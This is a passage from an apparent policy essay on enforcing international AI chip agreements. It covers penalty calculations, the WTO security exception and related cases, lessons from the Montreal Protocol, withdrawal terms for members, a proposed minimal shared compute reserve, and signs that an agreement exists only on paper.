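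| 10% | +$50 million | +$40 million | +$20 million |
| 30% | +$30 million | $0 | −$60 million |
| 60% | $0 | −$60 million | −$180 million |

If a member would gain $60 million by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $600 million to make cheating a loss on average. Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and is usually better because penalties also harm the members that impose them. A member may also doubt that the others will impose the penalty. If it expects them to do so only half the time, a $200 million penalty with a 60% chance of detection is no longer enough to make cheating a loss on average.

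Delay weakens penalties too. Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on its road and rail traffic took almost 31 months from the request for talks to publication of the WTO's panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). A government gaining $5 million a month from a breach would have made over $150 million in that time. WTO remedies generally require a government to stop a breach but not to pay for the harm it has already caused. An AI agreement should calculate the penalty from the day the breach began.

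The table cannot include every motive. A government that thinks secret training will give it a military lead may value that lead at far more than $60 million, and losing some chip deliveries would not deter it.

### What members can withhold

| Benefit | Effect on the offender | Cost to the members withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Grows over months, because existing chips keep working | Lost sales, which are small if other buyers are waiting |
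| AI or cloud services | Immediate, and may reach hospitals | Lost fees and the trust of other customers |
| Market access | Gradual, and falls on exporters | Higher prices at home, and a possible WTO complaint |
| Funds | Begins at the next payment | None, but works only on members that receive money |

Withholding chips is usually the best first response to a breach, because members can do it in stages without interrupting the offender's public services. Funds are the easiest benefit to withhold, but the states that depend on them are rarely the ones whose breaches are most dangerous.

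Cable and satellite links should not be on the list. If Portugal shut down EllaLink to punish Brazil, Brazilian hospitals and banks would lose capacity although they had broken no rule. Cape Verde, which also uses the cable, would suffer too. The Russian restrictions that Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) analyse in *Separating the political from the economic* also affected third countries, because they applied to Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Cutting off a satellite service could leave a remote clinic with no connection at all.

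The threat to shut down the cable would also be hard to believe, because Portuguese companies need the cable too. Suppose Brazil's breach costs Portugal $40 million, and a shutdown would cost Brazil $200 million and Portugal $120 million. Brazil might reasonably put the chance of a shutdown at 10%, which makes its expected loss $20 million. If pausing chip deliveries would cost Brazil $100 million and the other members only $5 million, Brazil might put the chance of a pause at 90%, so its expected loss from this milder threat would be $90 million. A group should not rely on governments carrying out threats that are costly to themselves, although they sometimes do so to protect their reputations.

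### The security exception

Members that withhold chips or market access from outsiders may have to defend themselves at the WTO. Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) extends most-favoured-nation treatment to exports and bans most export restrictions other than duties. Article XXI exempts action that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or military supplies, or is taken during war or another "emergency in international relations".

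No WTO panel had interpreted this exception before Russia – Traffic in Transit in 2019. Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and had banned some altogether. It argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, so the panel could not review the matter. The United States also thought the panel should make no findings.

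The panel rejected Russia's argument that nobody could review its decision. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the panel's reasoning. The panel decides, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency exists. An emergency means armed conflict, the threat of armed conflict, a crisis or general instability in or around a state, and a political or economic quarrel is not enough. A government may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and in more detail the further the situation is from war. The measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. If they are, the government decides whether they are necessary. Russia won the case because it met all these conditions.

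The panel found support in the 1947 drafting record. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the wording, warned that too broad an exception would "permit anything under the sun". The United States now wants an exception close to that broad, and in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) it asks members to adopt an official interpretation. Under the American text, a panel would only record that a government had invoked the exception, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

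### Would restrictions on outsiders survive a challenge?

China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022 but had not taken the case to a panel when Jaffe (2026) wrote *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. Jaffe considers the outcome "a close call". Two panels rejected American security defences in December 2022, one over steel and aluminium duties and the other over labels on goods from Hong Kong. Both found no emergency of the kind the security exception requires. Kim (2025) reads the panels as confining the exception to war or a complete break in relations, which seems stricter than the 2019 ruling.

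Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to rely on the exception's wording about military supplies. Reports that Chinese military bodies have bought Nvidia chips would support that argument, but no panel has ruled on that wording. History also favours the United States, as Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to 1 when it challenged American export licensing in 1949.

A group's defence would probably be weaker than that of the United States alone. Article XXI protects each government's own security interests, so Costa Rica would have to explain how a chip sale to Indonesia threatened its own security. A rule aimed at a particular army's suppliers fits the exception far better than a ban on every country that has not joined. If the members also said they wanted to keep their commercial lead, they would come close to relabelling trade interests as security interests, the abuse the 2019 panel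 described.

Winning a case may not help an outsider much. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has no judges because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026, a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The United States did this in February 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It had lost a case about its tax credits, and the members then dropped the plan to adopt the ruling (SUFE Academic Newsletter, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*).

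The EU, Japan, Australia, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against Japan over a chip restriction, while the United States could defend the same restriction indefinitely. A group should agree in advance to share the cost if an outsider wins the right to retaliate against one of its members.

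Large outsiders retaliate without waiting for a ruling. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, citing US chip controls. In 2025, the United States agreed to pause one of its newer export rules for a year in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. A small country without such minerals needs a working court more, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) gives little reason to expect one soon.

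An AI agreement could borrow a Biden administration proposal from December 2024, under which a country harmed by a security measure could seek compensation without asking anyone to judge whether the measure was justified. Within a small group, this would let a government keep its secrets while requiring it to compensate members harmed by its measure. IELP Blog notes that it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the proposal.

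### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The best precedent for trade measures against outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties banned trade in those chemicals with non-parties, and later banned imports of products such as refrigerators that contained them, so countries that stayed outside lost customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and no country has challenged the bans under the GATT or at the WTO.

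The conditions were unusually good:

- The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community, which made most of the chemicals, all took part. A chip group aimed at China would leave out a major producer.
- Substitutes for the chemicals existed or were on the way. A country cut off from advanced AI chips has nothing as good to buy.
- Scientists largely agreed on the danger, and ozone loss threatened everyone. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and many see a chip ban as a way to hold them back.
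- An outsider that followed the rules could trade like a party without joining. Chip groups so far have offered no such right.
- Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
- The atmosphere revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists detected unexplained emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Chips leave no such trace.

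A group could copy the fund and the equal treatment of non-members that comply, and both would strengthen its case at the WTO. The group cannot create substitutes or scientific agreement through better drafting.

### When the strongest member breaks the rules or leaves

In the payoff example, suppose the other members could impose only $20 million of losses on the United States. It would still gain $40 million by cheating even if they were certain to catch it. The Netherlands and Taiwan could do much more damage by withholding chipmaking machines or chips, but they would hurt their own companies and strain relations with a country they rely on for defence.

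In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) describe how quickly access can end. They write that on 13 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models to American citizens. Anthropic instead withdrew both models worldwide, and the EU's extensive AI laws could not keep them available in Europe.

A powerful member may also leave to avoid a penalty. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 2011, when it was far above its emissions target. Its government said that staying would have cost about C$14 billion. Leaving can also be a step towards the very activity that a treaty forbids. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Exit terms for an AI agreement should address both problems:

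> A party may leave on 12 months' notice and shall meet all its obligations until then. Chips it received under the agreement remain open to inspection for three years after it leaves. Leaving does not cancel penalties for earlier breaches. The agreement continues among the remaining parties.

Nobody can force a former member to admit inspectors, but the others can refuse it spare parts and new chips until it does. They could also require a deposit on joining, which a member would lose if it left without meeting the terms for withdrawal. Neither measure would restrain the United States much. The other members can better protect themselves by making sure the agreement works without it, which means keeping the secretariat, records and encryption keys outside the United States and avoiding any rule that lets one departure end the agreement.

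### The case for a minimal reserve

García-Herrero and Dutta argue that states other than the United States and China should hold some computing power of their own. They define "programmable sovereignty" as governing AI through rules, backed by a deliberately small amount of shared hardware. This reserve would keep essential services running during a cut-off, so a government could negotiate instead of accepting whatever terms it is offered. It would not replace American or Chinese systems. They compare it to a spare wheel and claim only that it makes dependence reversible.

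They think a coalition could assemble this reserve because its members have different strengths. On their scorecards, the EU leads on five of seven measures of governance but is weak in nine of eleven layers of AI production. Taiwan leads in making chips and scores at the bottom on every governance measure. The scores are judgements rather than precise measurements, but the pattern is plausible. They also suggest that Washington could not easily block the coalition, but this is less clear, because the United States might use its licensing power over foreign-made chips to stop members from replacing their reserve as it aged.

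The more basic objection is that many states cannot afford even a minimum. For a government that spends $3 billion a year, 10,000 H100s at $310 million would be about a tenth of the budget, not counting electricity or replacements a few years later. Ten such governments could split the cost at $31 million each, but each would then have only 1,000 chips. Larger economies struggle too. India had installed about 34,000 of the 100,000 processors it wanted by the end of 2026, and it still depended on foreign chips and cloud companies.

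Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) reports that supporters of a European alternative at every layer want a much larger sum, €300 billion over ten years. That is the cost of something close to self-sufficiency, which García-Herrero and Dutta consider unnecessary, so it does not refute them. But they define the minimum by what it must do rather than by a number of chips, which makes it hard for a finance minister to judge whether the country can afford it.

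A government could also pay for a reserve and still depend on its supplier. Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may let sellers decide what sovereignty means. A reserve that can't start without its supplier's permission would be useless in a dispute with the supplier's government, so members should test it with the supplier disconnected.

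García-Herrero and Dutta admit they have not solved the problem of members leaving. A country that builds enough capacity of its own has less reason to share it. They recommend agreeing on the rules before building anything, which helps but does not remove the temptation to leave. Placing each member's share of the chips in another member's territory would make it harder for a member that leaves to take its chips back.

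A small reserve is still worth having for hospitals and payment systems, which often do not need the best model. The poorest members are the most exposed to a cut-off and would otherwise have the least protection, so they will need a right to use the reserve at a price they can afford, probably through a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

### Signs that an agreement exists only on paper

Governments can cooperate effectively without publishing a text, as the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines showed. An outsider should therefore look at what members do. These are warning signs:

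- No member has changed its laws, licences or budget since signing.
- The text has no deadlines, or members miss them without explanation. In 2000 the EU set out to raise research spending from 2% to 3% of its economy by 2010. Brookings puts the figure at 2.1% some 25 years later.
- Nobody publishes progress. Brookings makes this criticism of an AI auditing initiative announced at the 2025 Paris summit.
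- Inspectors never report a discrepancy. Among thousands of chips and dozens of sites, some records should be wrong.
- No member has turned down a profitable sale because of the agreement.
- Money appears in announcements but not in signed contracts.
- The strongest member uses exceptions that the others could not use.
- The share of essential services with no alternative supplier stays the same from year to year. García-Herrero and Dutta propose tracking this figure.

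Some of these signs are normal in the first year, because laws and contracts take time. If most of them remain after three years, companies and neighbouring governments should plan as if the agreement did not exist.
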